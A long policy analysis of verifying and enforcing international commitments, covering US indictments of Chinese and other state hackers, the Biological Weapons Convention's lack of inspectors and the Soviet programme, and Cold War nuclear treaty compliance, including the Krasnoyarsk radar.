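In *Persistent Enforcement*, Hinck and Maurer (2020) include more credible attribution among the benefits to American officials of charging someone they may never catch. To obtain an indictment, prosecutors must persuade a grand jury that there is probable cause, and they must be ready to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt at trial. They often publish photographs, internet searches and hackers' chat messages with their superiors. Other governments can examine this material, which they cannot do with an anonymous briefing. But a grand jury hears only the prosecution's side, and no defence lawyer tests the evidence unless a defendant appears in court.

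The attack on Sony Pictures shows the value of this evidence and how long it can take to assemble. When the FBI blamed North Korea in 2014, some security experts were sceptical. In 2018 prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer, Park Jin Hyok, and published extensive technical detail to support the accusation. North Korea replied that he did not exist. The new evidence came almost four years after the attack and had little effect on policy.

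A charge also puts the accused at risk of arrest in any country that cooperates with American police, and they can't safely keep money there. Publicity can harm their colleagues too. After several governments named Russian military intelligence officers in 2018, the investigative group Bellingcat used the names to find a vehicle register that listed 305 apparent operatives.

An indictment can also prepare the way for police to seize web domains and for the Treasury to freeze assets. In 2014 the Justice Department announced charges against a Russian criminal, Evgeniy Bogachev, and an international operation against his network of hijacked computers. He had used the network to rob banks and collect information for Russian intelligence, so the operation disrupted both.

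Despite these benefits, the charges also carry risks. Evidence from spying may be inadmissible, or may show the other side how the Americans obtained it. Foreign prosecutors may charge American hackers in return. If the United States charges some hackers and not others, a government whose hackers were not charged may conclude that the United States tolerates what they did.

### The sanctions threat and the Obama-Xi pledge

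China is the best test of whether criminal charges can change a government's behaviour, because its president made a specific promise after the charges and a private company was already counting intrusions.

A month after the indictment, Canadian police arrested Su Bin, a Chinese businessman in the aerospace trade, at the request of the United States. He had told military hackers which files to steal on the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-35 fighter. The arrest drew little public attention, but Hinck and Maurer cite later reporting that Chinese officials considered it more significant than the charges against the five officers. That is plausible, since Su Bin was in custody, while the officers could avoid trial by staying in China. Su Bin later pleaded guilty.

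In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed the Treasury to freeze the property of people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks. At the end of August, newspapers reported that his administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies and individuals. A week before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Obama told business leaders that he was preparing measures to show China that the United States was more than "mildly upset".

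Before Xi arrived, China made a first concession by arresting some hackers at the US government's request. Robert Knake of the Council on Foreign Relations thought that even a token arrest showed that China was willing to do more than listen to complaints. On 25 September Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage.

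The pledge was not legally binding and did not cover spying for national security, so whether a theft violated it depended on the thief's purpose. FireEye noted that some stolen data, such as navigation technology, could be equally useful to an army and a company. Goldsmith and Williams later doubted that the two governments had ever agreed on what the pledge's words meant.

No compliance body checked the pledge either. The United States relied on its own intelligence and on security companies that searched their customers' networks for intruders, with the customers' permission. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that when FireEye published its count in June 2016, an American official said the government would consider it in its monitoring but was not ready to declare that China was fully complying.

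### FireEye's count of intrusions

FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it believed to be based in China or working for Chinese interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it identified 262 network break-ins by these groups. Of these, 182 were into the networks of American organisations and 80 were into networks in 25 other countries.

The company counted the intrusions active in each month. The count fell by over 90%, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). An intrusion may last for months, so the monthly figures overlap and add up to more than 262.

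FCW also contrasted the 60 to 70 Chinese groups FireEye tracked in 2013 with only 13 after September 2015. This exaggerates the change, because the 13 were just the groups that broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. FireEye saw others at work in Russia and around Asia over the same months.

The monthly count is also incomplete, because FireEye could see only its customers' networks and whatever else its tools picked up. The national security blog emptywheel objected that the report did not show where the decline had occurred, and that the latest figures might rise as companies discovered old intrusions. Late discovery probably made the spring of 2016 look quieter than it was, but it is a poor explanation for the whole decline, because companies had already had nearly two years to find the intrusions of mid-2014.

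### Why the intrusions fell

The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot have started it. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and suggested that China might have arranged it to avoid embarrassment during the summit.

The charges fit the timing much better, since the fall began within weeks of their announcement. A Washington Post report of late 2015, summarised in Benton Institute's *Following US indictments, Chinese military scaled back hacks on American industry*, also found that the army had cut back its hacking after the indictment. Some officials and analysts told the newspaper that the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian spy agency, was still stealing commercial secrets on a large scale. If so, the charges may have restrained the organisation they exposed without changing the government's policy.

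Xi was also reorganising his armed forces. After taking power in late 2012, he began a campaign against corruption, which threatened officers who used state computers and staff to steal for themselves. In February 2014 he took charge of a new body for internet security. Goldsmith, writing on Lawfare in 2016, read FireEye's report as giving these reforms the main credit and American pressure a supporting role. The campaign and the new body came early enough to explain the decline, but the formal reorganisation that put military hackers under a single command came too late, since Xi ordered it on the last day of 2015.

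The reforms and the charges may have reinforced each other. An indictment that listed what Chinese officers had stolen from foreign companies would have helped a leader who wanted to know what his officers were doing. FireEye's data cannot separate their effects, and Kevin Mandia of FireEye credited a combination of causes, including the threat of sanctions.

Goldsmith and Williams attribute the apparent slowdown partly to hackers who had learned to hide their tracks, or their links to the state. FireEye's evidence is mixed. One group replaced many of its tools after researchers exposed them in late 2014, while another used the same tools against chemical companies for two years. FireEye saw no coordinated change of method across the groups. A third group stopped attacking organisations in the United States but went on breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. This looks more like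 a response to American pressure than better concealment, but it is only one group.

Concealment is a particular problem when the parties to a pledge must monitor it themselves, because the number of detected thefts falls whether a government keeps its word or hides its thefts better.

### The return of commercial hacking

By late 2017 American researchers were reporting more Chinese theft of trade secrets. Some attributed the revival to China moving the work from the army to the Ministry of State Security. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement (The Washington Times, 2018).

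Prosecutors stepped up their efforts over the same period. In November 2017 they published charges against three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, for hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the technology company Trimble. The alleged thefts had continued until May 2017, well after the pledge. The Justice Department had asked China for help and received no meaningful response. It did not accuse the Chinese government in the indictment, although outside researchers had linked Boyusec to the Ministry of State Security. Boyusec disbanded a month later because of the exposure, but its hackers could have found work elsewhere.

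In December 2018, prosecutors charged two men with a 12-year hacking campaign, known as Cloudhopper, against companies that run computer systems for hundreds of others. According to the indictment, the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The American government used the case to declare that China had broken its promise, and 12 allies issued statements condemning China's conduct. This was attribution at its most effective, because the prosecutors' evidence had helped persuade other governments to take a public position.

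But the United States did not follow it with sanctions. The Justice Department had wanted to sanction several firms, but the Treasury blocked the idea because it feared harming trade talks with China. FDD (2020), a dataset from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, shows that Washington had relied almost entirely on indictments in Chinese cases but often added financial sanctions in Russian ones.

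### Failure or persistent enforcement

Goldsmith and Williams (2018), in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, judged the policy by its stated aims and called it a "magnificent failure". They argued mainly that no government would change course over so small a penalty. A few hackers lose the chance to travel, while China gains billions of dollars' worth of technology and a huge store of data on Americans. They also denied that the charges had established a norm, because states constantly break the supposed rule with few consequences.

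They also argued that charges might do harm. When a government announces a huge theft, names the thieves and then does nothing more, other countries learn that its defences are poor and that it will not retaliate. Secret retaliation doesn't change that impression, because those countries never hear of it. They acknowledged that the indictments might be working together with tariffs or covert operations in ways the public could not see.

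Hinck and Maurer largely agree about deterrence, finding that on the record to 2019 charges did not seem to hurt governments enough to make them stop hacking. But they disagree that charges should be judged by whether they end the hacking. They compare them to police work against organised crime, which reduces criminals' gains and catches some of them without any hope of ending crime. On this view, an indictment is worthwhile if it breaks up a front company, helps allies act together or makes contractors more wary of government work.

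This standard is more realistic but hard to fail, because almost any indictment inconveniences somebody. To show that the policy's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, its defenders would need evidence that state hackers did less damage than they would have done without it. But Federal Times' *New report questions effectiveness of cyber indictments* (2019) quoted the security company CrowdStrike as seeing no sign that the indicted state groups were becoming less active.

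Later research has not settled the matter. Machtiger (2022) classified all the indictments published by then according to the hackers' status, their goals, their targets and the crimes charged, and proposed a framework for deciding when to charge. The classification helps to show whom prosecutors choose, but not what the hackers would have done if they had not been charged. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* comes closer to measuring an effect. It tracks sightings of "indicators of compromise", the technical traces by which defenders recognise an attacker, for up to 150 days before and after their publication. Attackers had abandoned most of the resources involved before the indicators were published, and publication explained little of what the attackers did. The study covers security companies' reports, not indictments, but prosecutors are usually even slower to publish. In one case they published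 charges in October 2018 over hacking that had ended in May 2015. The technical details in an indictment are therefore unlikely to disrupt much.

The contrast between 2015 and 2018 is probably the best evidence on what charges can do. In 2015 the United States backed its charges with a believable threat of sanctions just before a summit that Xi wanted to go well, and it obtained a promise from China. It got no new promise in 2018, when it had stronger evidence and more allies but withheld the sanctions. Relations were also far worse by then, so sanctions might have failed too. Still, the charges seem to have mattered to China's leaders mainly as a sign of what might follow.

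### Arrests in third countries

The most careful count of defendants, by Hinck and Maurer, found 24 cases against 93 foreigners from 2014 to May 2019. Police had arrested 6% of them, compared with roughly one in three of the people charged by the International Criminal Court. Seven of the cases concerned China, seven Iran, six Russia, three Syria and one North Korea. The count includes online influence campaigns and some cases in which prosecutors did not openly accuse a government. The Internet Governance Project's *Are Indictments in Absentia an Effective Deterrent for Cyber Attacks* (2019) used a narrower definition and found 14 indictments of absent state-backed hackers by July 2019, along with 25 of ordinary cybercriminals.

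If a hacker knew he would be charged and had a 6% chance of arrest, the penalty would have to be about 17 times his gain to deter him. Most hackers can expect never to be charged, so deterring them would take an even larger penalty.

The few defendants police caught were contractors, criminals or sympathisers, not serving officers. Canada arrested Karim Baratov, who had helped Russian intelligence officers break into email accounts in the Yahoo case, and an American court sentenced him to five years. Germany handed over a member of the Syrian Electronic Army, a group of hackers who supported the Assad government. Turkey arrested an Iranian, Nima Golestaneh, who pleaded guilty in the United States to hacking an engineering company. Obama pardoned him weeks later as part of the nuclear negotiations with Iran.

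Intelligence officers do travel abroad. In April 2018, the Netherlands caught four Russian military intelligence officers trying to spy on the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague. The Dutch expelled them. The men carried diplomatic passports, the Dutch regarded the operation as a military matter, and the Americans apparently had no charges ready. By the time American prosecutors published an indictment in October, the officers were back in Russia.

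A US grand jury indicted Xu Zewei, a Chinese contractor, in November 2023, and the charges were still secret when he flew to Milan for a holiday in July 2025. Italian police arrested him at the airport. A Milan court and Italy's justice minister approved his extradition, and he pleaded not guilty before a judge in Houston in April 2026, according to Punto Informatico's *Estradato negli USA hacker del gruppo Silk Typhoon*. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of violating his rights.

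Prosecutors say Xu worked for a company called Shanghai Powerock under the direction of Chinese state security officers. They accuse him of stealing COVID-19 research from American universities in 2020 and then joining the Hafnium campaign, which exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers and hit more than 12,700 American organisations (KRIS TV's *Chinese national extradited to the US to face charges*). His alleged accomplice, Zhang Yu, is still at large.

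Microsoft released patches for the flaws in March 2021, and the intrusions described in the indictment ended that June. Xu was arrested four years later, too late to protect any of the victims. Shanghai Powerock is one of several Chinese companies that hack for the government, so officials can hire others. The case may deter the people they try to hire more than it deters officers, who can stay in China for their whole careers. A young programmer who wants to visit Europe now has to consider that he may already be under indictment in Texas.

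That uncertainty depends on secrecy, while attribution, sanctions and joint statements by allies depend on publicity. The accused stays at home if prosecutors announce a charge at once. But if they keep it sealed, they may wait years for him to travel, and in the meantime they can't use the indictment to persuade other governments or put pressure on his own.

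## The Biological Weapons Convention, a ban without inspectors

Indictments depend on one country's detectives and courts, whereas the members of a treaty can check one another. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons, has been a half-century test of whether they can do so with almost no institutions to help them. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper from the convention's small secretariat, counts 189 member states but notes that no international organisation implements the convention. The Soviet Union, which helped to negotiate the convention, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member.

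### A weapon defined by its purpose

Article I forbids members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, including protection against disease or attack. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver germs or toxins for hostile purposes.

The convention defines what it bans by purpose and contains no list of forbidden germs. A list would soon be out of date, and it would outlaw work that medicine needs. Vaccine makers grow dangerous bacteria in large tanks, doctors inject tiny doses of botulinum toxin (one of the most poisonous substances known), and army laboratories keep anthrax to test vaccines and detectors. Defining the ban by purpose allows all of this and still covers any germ that someone engineers in the future.

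The drawback is that inspectors cannot tell a laboratory's purpose from its equipment, since the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon. Quantity is a poor guide too, because a laboratory could grow a few legal vials of bacteria into a military stock within weeks. To prove a violation, outsiders usually need evidence of intent, such as orders, munitions, test records or testimony from someone who worked there.

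The negotiators knew the convention had no way to check compliance. The Soviet Union opposed inspections on its territory, and Western governments accepted the ban anyway because they thought little was at stake. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them alongside nuclear weapons.

### Consultation, complaint and declarations

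Article V obliges members to consult one another about any problem with the convention, and members later agreed that any of them can call a formal meeting of all the others. Members at the meeting can hear experts and question the accused state, but they cannot send anyone to investigate on site. Decisions require consensus, so the accused state can block an adverse finding. Cuba called the first such meeting in 1997, when it accused the United States of dropping a crop pest from an aircraft. The United States said the pilot had released smoke to make himself visible to another plane. A group of diplomats under a British chairman studied the evidence and reported that it could not reach a definite conclusion.

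Article VI lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate, and all members must cooperate if it does. But the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council is unlikely to order an investigation of any of them. The UN secretary-general can separately investigate reports that someone has used biological weapons, but cannot investigate suspicious laboratories.

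Since 1987 members have also exchanged annual declarations covering high-security laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, vaccine plants, relevant laws and past weapons work. Participation has grown slowly, from 106 states in 2023 to a record 113 in 2024, according to CBW Events (2025), a reporting service that follows the convention's meetings. Two in five members did not submit a declaration in 2024. By 12 September 2025, 108 states had submitted that year's declaration.

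Shearer, Potter and colleagues add in *BWC confidence building measures* that many declarations are closed to the public, few people analyse them and there are doubts about their accuracy. The secretariat has four staff, who collect the declarations and organise meetings but do not inspect anything. The Soviet Union took part from the first year without disclosing its offensive programme.

### The Soviet programme

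The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and began a major expansion of its biological weapons work the following year. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and made some medical products. The armed forces also ran their own laboratories. Estimates of the total workforce at its peak reach about 60,000, but they rely heavily on participants' recollections.

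The scientists worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and bred some bacteria to resist antibiotics. Ken Alibek, who directed a Biopreparat plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, later said that the plant could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax powder in less than a year if war had come. By his account, many of his colleagues assumed that the Americans were cheating too, which the convention gave them no way to check.

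An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The spores had escaped from a military laboratory known as Compound 19, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the KGB seized hospital records. After rumours reached the West, the United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and Moscow again blamed the meat.

The story was hard to disprove from abroad because anthrax occurs naturally in the region's livestock and people can catch it by eating infected animals. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from the laboratory. But when Soviet doctors presented the official account in the United States in 1988, some scientists found it plausible, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons.

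Meselson could investigate on site only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1992 and 1993 his team interviewed the victims' families and mapped where each victim had been during the day. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19, and animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979. Two local pathologists had kept tissue samples hidden from the KGB, and these showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson and his colleagues published the proof in 1994. They used ordinary epidemiological methods, so a neutral team with free access to the city could probably have settled the question in 1979.

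### Defectors, admission and failed visits

It took an insider to reveal the rest of the programme, because access to one city would not have done so. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a business trip to France in October 1989. He described work on a scale that Western intelligence agencies had not suspected.

Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet government in private because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, whose reforms they supported. In January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. They saw equipment that made little sense for civilian research, but their hosts denied any offensive purpose. Soviet experts visited American sites that December. Alibek, by then Biopreparat's deputy head, went with them. He later said the trip had convinced him that the United States had no biological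 weapons programme. He moved there in 1992 and told the Americans what he knew.

Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to end. In May he acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open their sites to one another, starting with non-military ones. Experts from the three countries exchanged visits in 1993 and 1994, but the governments could not agree on terms for visiting military sites. Russia insisted on equal access to Western facilities, including those of private drug companies. By the mid-1990s the process had stalled, and no Western team had entered the main Russian military laboratories at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad and Yekaterinburg.

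The ban took effect in March 1975. The United States publicly voiced suspicion five years later, Pasechnik supplied evidence from inside the Soviet programme after 14 years, and Russia admitted the programme after 17. Suspicion about the Sverdlovsk accident arose within a year, but admission took 13 years and independent proof took 15. None of this was timely, since the Soviet Union had many years to build and keep whatever it wanted.

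### How far defectors can replace inspectors

Defectors can reveal what the work was for, which the convention's definition makes hard to establish. But they appear by chance, and a small programme has fewer people who might talk. If the Soviet programme employed an average of 35,000 people between 1975 and 1989, they did 490,000 person-years of secret work before a senior scientist defected. At that rate, a programme with 500 staff would last nearly a thousand years on average before losing one. The estimate rests on a single defection from a country that few people could leave, and scientists who can travel freely may talk much sooner. Even so, a small team of loyal specialists can't be counted on to produce a defector.

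A defector may also lie. An Iraqi exile code-named "Curveball" told German officials that Iraq had built mobile germ factories. The United States used his claims to justify invading Iraq in 2003, although American officials had not been able to question him properly before the war. Searchers found no such factories, and he later admitted making the story up. Pasechnik's account was more credible partly because Western experts could visit some of the places he described.

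Even a truthful defector may not help with attribution, because intelligence agencies tend to keep his evidence secret to protect him and their own sources. Other treaty members then have to take one government's word that a violation occurred. The British largely kept Pasechnik's evidence secret for several years.

### The inspection protocol and its collapse

Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War drew attention to its biological weapons programme. With the Cold War also over, many governments thought the convention could finally have inspectors. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes the negotiations that followed, in which Borrie and Lennane took part as diplomats.

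A group of government experts examined 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that combinations of them would strengthen the convention. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995 and lasted 24 sessions. By 2001 the draft contained more than 1,000 pairs of square brackets, which marked disputed wording. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, wrote a compromise text that would have required members to declare their most relevant facilities and accept short visits to them. It would also have let a new organisation investigate suspected violations.

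The United States rejected the protocol in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats because a government with a secret weapons laboratory would leave it off its declaration. Even at a declared site, staff could clean the equipment before inspectors arrived and show them a vaccine plant. Inspections would also expose honest countries' secrets. A visit to a biodefence laboratory might reveal which germs American troops could not yet withstand, and drug companies feared that inspectors would steal valuable strains and production methods. The transparency-security trade-off is severe here because biological inspections would be both intrusive and inconclusive.

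Supporters replied that inspections did not have to be perfect. Once a state must declare certain facilities, hiding one is itself a violation, and the accuser no longer has to prove what it was for. A cheating state would have to keep the whole site secret or maintain a convincing cover story for visitors, and either would cost money and increase the risk of a mistake. Hosts could also cover sensitive equipment and limit sampling, as they do when chemical weapons inspectors visit commercial plants.

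UN inspections in Iraq after 1991 partly support this reply. The inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used, and that about 17 tonnes of it was missing. Iraq admitted to an offensive programme in July 1995 and disclosed more after a senior official, Hussein Kamel, defected in August. But the inspectors needed four years to get that admission, even with far stronger powers than the protocol would have created. The Security Council had imposed those powers on a defeated country.

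On this evidence, the United States was probably right that the protocol would have missed a small, well-hidden programme. Its case for treating that as decisive was less convincing, because the alternative was no inspections at all. A Soviet-sized programme, with dozens of sites and tens of thousands of staff, would have been much harder to hide behind false declarations.

The American worry about secrets had a basis. In September 2001 press reports revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small production plant made from commercially available equipment. The government regarded the work as defensive because it was meant to show what an enemy could do, and had left the projects out of its annual declarations. A foreign inspector who found the model bomb would have had to take the government's word about its purpose.

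Revill and colleagues note that some other major powers partly shared the American concerns, and that most Western delegations had already replaced the word "verification" with softer terms. Several states, including China and Iran, had objected to Tóth's text and wanted to return to the old draft. Industry was another obstacle, because biological companies never supported inspections. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector, thought chemical companies had accepted them partly out of guilt about their role in chemical warfare, and biological companies felt no such guilt. In December 2001 the United States called for ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

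### Russia's complaints of 2022

Two decades later, Russia tried the convention's remaining procedures. After invading Ukraine in February 2022, it accused the United States of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories that received American money. The United States said the money came from a programme set up after the Soviet collapse to secure dangerous materials, and that the programme now helped Ukraine detect outbreaks.

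Russia invoked Article V to call a formal meeting, which took place in Geneva in August and September. The United States and Ukraine answered Russia's questions in writing and in person. Russia was not satisfied, but most of the governments that spoke did not share its suspicions, and the meeting ended without an agreed conclusion.

In October Russia became the first country to lodge a complaint under Article VI. It asked the Security Council to set up a commission of inquiry consisting of the Council's own members, which would have included both the accuser and the accused. On 2 November the proposal received two of the nine votes it needed. Russia and China voted for it, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. UN disarmament officials had told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that they had neither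 the mandate nor the capacity to investigate.

The procedures failed both sides. If Russia's charge had been true, neither procedure could have proved it. The charge was almost certainly false, so the United States had reason to want a neutral team to clear its name, but no such team existed. Russia has kept making similar claims. In April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of its Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of breaking the convention through more than 300 laboratories around the world. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes that he offered no documentary evidence.

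American accusations against Russia have the same problem, although Russia's history makes them more believable. In its 2024 compliance report, the US State Department concluded that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes in violation of the convention, and raised concerns about China and Iran. Russia denies having one. Commercial satellite images published that year showed extensive new construction at Sergiyev Posad, one of the military sites that stayed closed in the 1990s. But images of a high-security laboratory cannot show whether the people inside are developing a vaccine or a weapon, and the intelligence behind the American findings is mostly secret.

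If those findings are right, two of the convention's 189 members have active biological weapons programmes. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, says the convention played a major part in preventing the spread of these weapons that many people had feared. It may have helped by making them disreputable. But most governments have had little use for weapons that are slow, unpredictable and liable to infect their own side. As with the International Criminal Court, members may comply only because they have little temptation not to.

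### Four years of talks about compliance

In December 2022 the members agreed to discuss verification for the first time since 2001. They set up a working group on seven subjects, including compliance, scientific advice and help for poorer countries, and allowed it to consider legally binding measures. The group works by consensus, as does the members' annual meeting. In December 2025 the annual meeting could not agree on its rules of procedure or its programme of work and closed on the first of its three days, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia's position in the dispute, according to CBW Events.

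By August 2026, the working group had provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text of its final report, including nearly all the passages on what future discussions of verification should cover, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Delegates had argued over whether any eventual arrangements could be "legally binding", a phrase the United States had questioned. Russia and Iran had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft.

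Provisional agreement binds nobody until the group adopts the whole report. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described export controls on biological materials and technology as particularly contested. Developing countries want easier access to these goods, and exporters want to keep the right to withhold them. A single government that cares mainly about exports can therefore hold up an agreement on verification.

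The group's last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. If the group reaches agreement, its recommendations will go to a conference of all members in 2027. Under the draft, another working group would continue discussing verification, so inspectors remain a distant prospect. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement the process might implode.

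### An AI system to verify the ban

President Trump proposed a different solution at the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025. He said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work.

There are few results so far. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, March 2026) describes ideas for verifying the convention with AI as largely untested and in some cases politically contentious, and reports that nobody had yet used AI tools even to support the annual declarations. The CBW Events reports on the August session mention AI as a danger, because researchers had used it to design new viruses, but do not mention an American verification system.

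AI could still help by comparing a country's declarations with its scientific papers, equipment purchases and satellite images, and flagging laboratories that do not match the declarations. Smith and colleagues suggest a more modest use, in which governments check their own reports for inconsistencies before submitting them. This would help honest governments make better declarations but would not expose dishonest ones.

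A system that searched for cheats would raise many false alarms, because violations are rare. Suppose 20,000 sites around the world could do weapons work and ten of them do. A very good system might identify nine of the ten and wrongly flag only 1% of the rest. It would produce about 209 alarms, of which 200 would be false. Somebody would have to visit the sites to find out which alarms were real, and the convention has no inspectors to do this.

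Revill and colleagues argued in 2022 that even the best technology would be of little use without a clear and accepted procedure for applying it. Ownership would also be a problem. If the United States built the system and chose its data, Russia would have little more reason to trust its alarms than the United States had to trust Russia's claims about Ukraine.

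## Nuclear arms limits checked by the two rivals themselves

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their nuclear forces in 1972, also without an inspectorate. They mostly kept to the main limits for half a century, partly because missile silos and submarines are much easier to find than germs. They also had less need to prove violations to other countries than members of the biological weapons treaty did, because each could act on what its own satellites showed and had enough weapons to respond without anyone's permission.

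### Limits on what satellites could count

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against missiles, so that neither side could hope to start a nuclear war and survive the retaliation. The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers on land and in submarines for five years.

Each government verified both agreements with its national technical means, tools for watching other states from outside, such as satellites and signals intelligence. In Article XII of the ABM Treaty (published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), the two sides promised not to interfere with each other's tools or deliberately hide things from them. Blinding a satellite became a violation, and so did camouflaging a silo, even if its contents were allowed. Garwin and Sagdeev, an American and a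 Soviet physicist, credit the treaty with setting the precedent for such clauses.

The Interim Agreement, in the text reprinted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), had the same clauses. Neither agreement's ban on concealment required either side to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that already built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

The Interim Agreement limited missile launchers because satellites could count them. Silos take many months to dig and cannot move, and submarines eventually have to leave their building halls. Missiles can be hidden in sheds, and photographs of them do not show how many warheads each one carries. The agreement therefore did not limit warheads, which allowed both sides to put several on each missile and enlarge their arsenals while complying.

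SALT II, a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never ratified, set a counting rule for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. If a side had ever tested a type of missile with such warheads, every launcher for that type counted as holding a multiple-warhead missile. The Soviet Union accepted the rule even for some silos in Ukraine that it said held single-warhead missiles. The rule overstated some forces, but it meant the two sides did not have to argue about what was inside each silo.

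### The commission for complaints

The 1972 agreements also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met privately in Geneva, usually twice a year. The commission could not rule on complaints, so it depended on both sides being willing to explain themselves.

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were often willing to address each other's concerns. When the Americans asked about silos of an unfamiliar design, the Soviets replied that they were for launch control, and later evidence supported this. When the Soviets complained about shelters that hid American silos during construction, the Americans made the shelters smaller. In 1976 the Soviets admitted that they were late in dismantling old launchers, and they caught up.

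The Carter administration told the Senate in 1979 that the Soviets had repeatedly exploited ambiguities, but had either stopped or given the Americans no further cause for concern. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Ronald Reagan, thought Carter's officials had settled disputes by accepting violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. According to Everard's *Arms Control Discourse*, the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission during its first term. Its largest complaint arose in those years.

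### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 an American satellite detected a huge radar under construction in the Siberian forest near Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country and looking across it could also guide interceptors towards incoming warheads. The Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 465 miles (750 kilometres) from the nearest border and looked out over 2,500 miles (4,000 kilometres) of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989).

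A photograph and a map were enough to show both facts. The Soviet government replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space. This relied on the treaty's agreed statements, which limited the power of large radars but exempted those used for space tracking, according to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The exemption depended on the radar's purpose, which a satellite could not photograph. But the radar was the same type as others the Soviet Union acknowledged were for early warning, so few American experts believed the explanation.

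American officials correctly identified the violation, but many of them probably misread the motive when they suspected preparations for a nationwide missile defence. Michael Krepon's *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019) draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts for a more mundane explanation. The Soviet Union needed early warning of attacks from the north-east, but a legal site such as Norilsk had harsh weather and no infrastructure for building a radar. The defence minister and the General Staff chose the cheaper inland site and used space tracking as the cover story.

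### Six years from discovery to admission

The Reagan administration raised the issue of the radar in the joint commission and through diplomats, but the Soviets would not stop the work. Washington called it "almost certainly" a violation in 1984 and a definite one in February 1985, according to *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press report in the CIA's files. Perle dismissed the commission as a forum for discussing ambiguities, when he saw the problem as violations. Pentagon officials proposed "offsetting violations" in response. But Kenneth Adelman, head of the American arms control agency, said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security, so there was little reason to rush.

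In February 1987 the Senate voted 93 to 2 for a resolution calling on the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar (Reagan Library, 1987). The Soviets let members of Congress tour the site that year and halted construction in October. An internal Soviet memo to the leadership, dated 21 November 1987, proposed trading the radar for concessions on two American radars, at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain, which Moscow considered violations too. Its signatories, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, would dismantle the equipment only as a last resort, and only if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years (National Security Archive, *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*).

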